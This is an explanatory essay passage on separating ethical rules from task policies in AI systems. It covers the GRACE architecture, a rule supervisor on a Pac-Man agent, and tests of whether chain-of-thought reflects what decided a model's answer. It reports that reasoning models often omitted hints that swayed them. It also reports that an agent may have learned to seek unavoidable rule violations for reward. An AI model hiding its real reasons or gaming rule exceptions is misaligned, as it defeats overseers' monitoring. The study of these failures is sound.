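When an overseer corrects GRACE, its Moral Module first checks whether it had already permitted the type of action the overseer expected. If not, the rules were at fault and the module revises them. Otherwise, the other modules carried out the rules incorrectly. With a single policy, an overseer can say that an answer was wrong but can't direct the correction at one part of the system.

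#### The therapy assistant's second message

In the paper's example, the assistant starts with a rule to protect sensitive data and a higher-ranked rule to follow the patient's wishes. After failing to respond to a patient who was going to the park to hurt themselves, it gains a rule to report foreseeable harm, and this new rule outranks the one about data. Then a patient writes that they are going to the park to hurt themselves and asks the assistant not to intervene.

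1. The Moral Module finds three relevant facts in the message: a location, a wish and a foreseeable harm. Each of them triggers a rule.
2. An effective report would have to disclose the location, so the rule about harm conflicts with the rule about data. The rule about harm ranks higher and defeats it.
3. The rule about harm also conflicts with the rule about wishes. Neither outranks the other, so the module permits both reporting the danger and staying out of it.
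4. The Decision-Making Module has to choose between them. In the example it decides to call for help, because this best fits its goal of providing therapy.

The Guard would block the call if, for instance, the number didn't belong to an emergency service.

The assistant does the right thing, but this is a strange result for an architecture meant to separate ethics from the pursuit of a task. The opaque part of the system makes the most serious moral decision in the example, and it does so on the basis of its task. If developers had trained the assistant to maximise patient satisfaction, it might have chosen differently, and the Moral Module would have permitted that too.

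With one more correction, the advisor would rank the rule about harm above the rule about wishes. But the rule about harm covers any foreseeable harm. If a patient plans to run a marathon on an injured knee and asks the assistant to tell nobody, the assistant would have to report it. The advisor would then need to object again and supply a narrower reason.

#### What researchers have built

The therapy assistant is hypothetical. Jahn and colleagues say that two proof-of-concept implementations, one for reinforcement learning and one for language models, show that the approach is feasible. Lisa Dargasz released both as software in January 2026, but the GRACE paper reports no measurements from either. It lists the main tests as future work: how much GRACE reduces task performance, how reliably it follows its norms, and whether it can learn from real overseers.

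The case for GRACE therefore rests mostly on its structure. Explicit rules are plausibly easier to challenge than a network's weights, but nobody has yet shown that a language model inside GRACE behaves better than the same model with a good constitution. The closest published measurements come from small simulated worlds, such as the bridge environment in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*.

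### A normative supervisor for Pac-Man

*Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2022) measures what happens when a separate rule module, called a normative supervisor, controls an agent that has learned to play Pac-Man. In the game, Pac-Man moves through a maze, eating food pellets and avoiding ghosts. After eating a power pellet, it can eat the ghosts for extra points. The supervisor applies a "vegan" rule that forbids eating ghosts.

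At every move, the supervisor works as follows:

1. It receives the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts, and the possible moves.
2. It adds statements that connect the rule to these moves. For example, going north counts as eating a ghost if an edible ghost is within reach to the north.
3. A theorem prover works out which moves the rule forbids.
4. The agent chooses the best of the remaining moves according to what it has learned.

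If every move is forbidden, the supervisor scores each one by the number of rules that still apply minus the number it defeats, and lets the agent choose among the highest-scoring moves. The theorem prover took about a millisecond on average.

The table gives results for an agent that had learned to hunt ghosts, over 1,000 games for each set of rules.

| Rules | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
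|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 1,608 | 1.74 |
| Don't eat ghosts | 90.7% | 1,210 | 0.04 |
| Also stay away from power pellets | 13.9% | 28 | 0 |
| Also stay out of the areas around them | 0% | −175 | 0 |

Without any retraining, the vegan rule cut the number of ghosts Pac-Man ate by 98%, and Pac-Man won as often as before. Its score fell mostly because it missed the 200 points awarded for each ghost. The supervisor's task was easy in one respect, however, because the game supplied every fact exactly.

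The last two rows show how separation can hurt performance. In the last row, the forbidden areas contain food that Pac-Man needs to win, so the rule itself makes winning impossible. In the row above it, Pac-Man had to avoid the power pellets, which it doesn't need to win, but it still lost most games. One reason is that the ban creates more places where ghosts can trap it. The other is that the trained part of the agent doesn't account for the ban. It keeps ranking the forbidden route first, the supervisor keeps removing that route, and the next best move may be to stand still until a ghost arrives.

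Pac-Man ate 43 ghosts in 1,000 games under the plain rule. When Neufeld and colleagues added an exception that let it eat ghosts freely after a first violation, it broke the rule 55 times, and a similar exception led to 57 violations. They suspect that the agent received more reward once it had broken the rule, and so learned to get into situations where a violation was unavoidable. This is a reasonable worry about any exception that rewards a violation, but the difference is small enough to be chance.

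The obvious remedy is to let the agent learn the rules. In *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022), the supervisor decides during training when to punish the agent for breaking a rule. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) also trains agents with penalties for violations. These methods resemble Constitutional AI because explicit rules determine the training signal and the agent then acts on what it has learned.

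According to AIhub, agents trained with restraining bolts also need retraining whenever the norms change, and developers have to find suitable penalties by trial and error. A later version, which treats each norm as a separate objective, is meant to overcome these limitations. With the original supervisor, a developer can change the rules while the agent is running, but the agent plans as if they didn't exist. An agent trained on the rules can take them into account when it plans, but it has to be retrained whenever a rule is added.

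### Written reasoning as a substitute for modules

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers can also train them to use written policies in that reasoning, as OpenAI did in *Deliberative Alignment* (2024). The care robot's model might write that the patient refused at 9:00, that harm begins at 13:00 and that preventing serious harm comes first, and then send a reminder. Although this text contains facts, a rule and a decision in the right order, the model may not provide the benefits of separate modules.

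Whether a language model keeps facts, rules and decisions separate depends on how the text it writes affects its decision. In the three-part design, the decision module receives only the facts and rules. A language model can draw on the whole conversation and everything it learned in training while it writes its conclusion. It could remind the patient because most robots in its training data did so, and its sentence about serious harm would be the same as if the harm had been the reason.

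Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning affects its action by editing the reasoning and letting the model continue. If they replace "preventing serious harm comes first" with "the refusal comes first" and the model still sends the reminder, the written rule didn't determine its action. If the action changes, the text has some influence, though perhaps only in that case.

Another test is to check whether the written reasoning mentions something that researchers know influenced the answer. In the 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Anthropic researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases in which a model switched to the hinted answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only about 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in about 39%. Newer models may do better or worse, but these results show that written reasoning can leave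 out what decided the answer.

The care robot's decision takes only a few steps, so a capable model could easily make it without writing out its reasoning. Written reasoning is still worth reading because it can reveal a mistaken fact or a bad intention. But a hospital can't assume that the model applied every rule it wrote down, or only those rules.

Developers could enforce the separation by calling a language model twice. The first call would extract the facts from the notes. The second would receive only those facts and the hospital's rules, and would choose an action. The hospital could then replace the rules or test the second call on every combination of facts, although the model might still misapply a rule because of something it learned in training. The second call would also lose much of what makes a language model useful here. If its input were only "refused" and "harm is close",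 it could not account for the patient's willingness to take the pill with breakfast.
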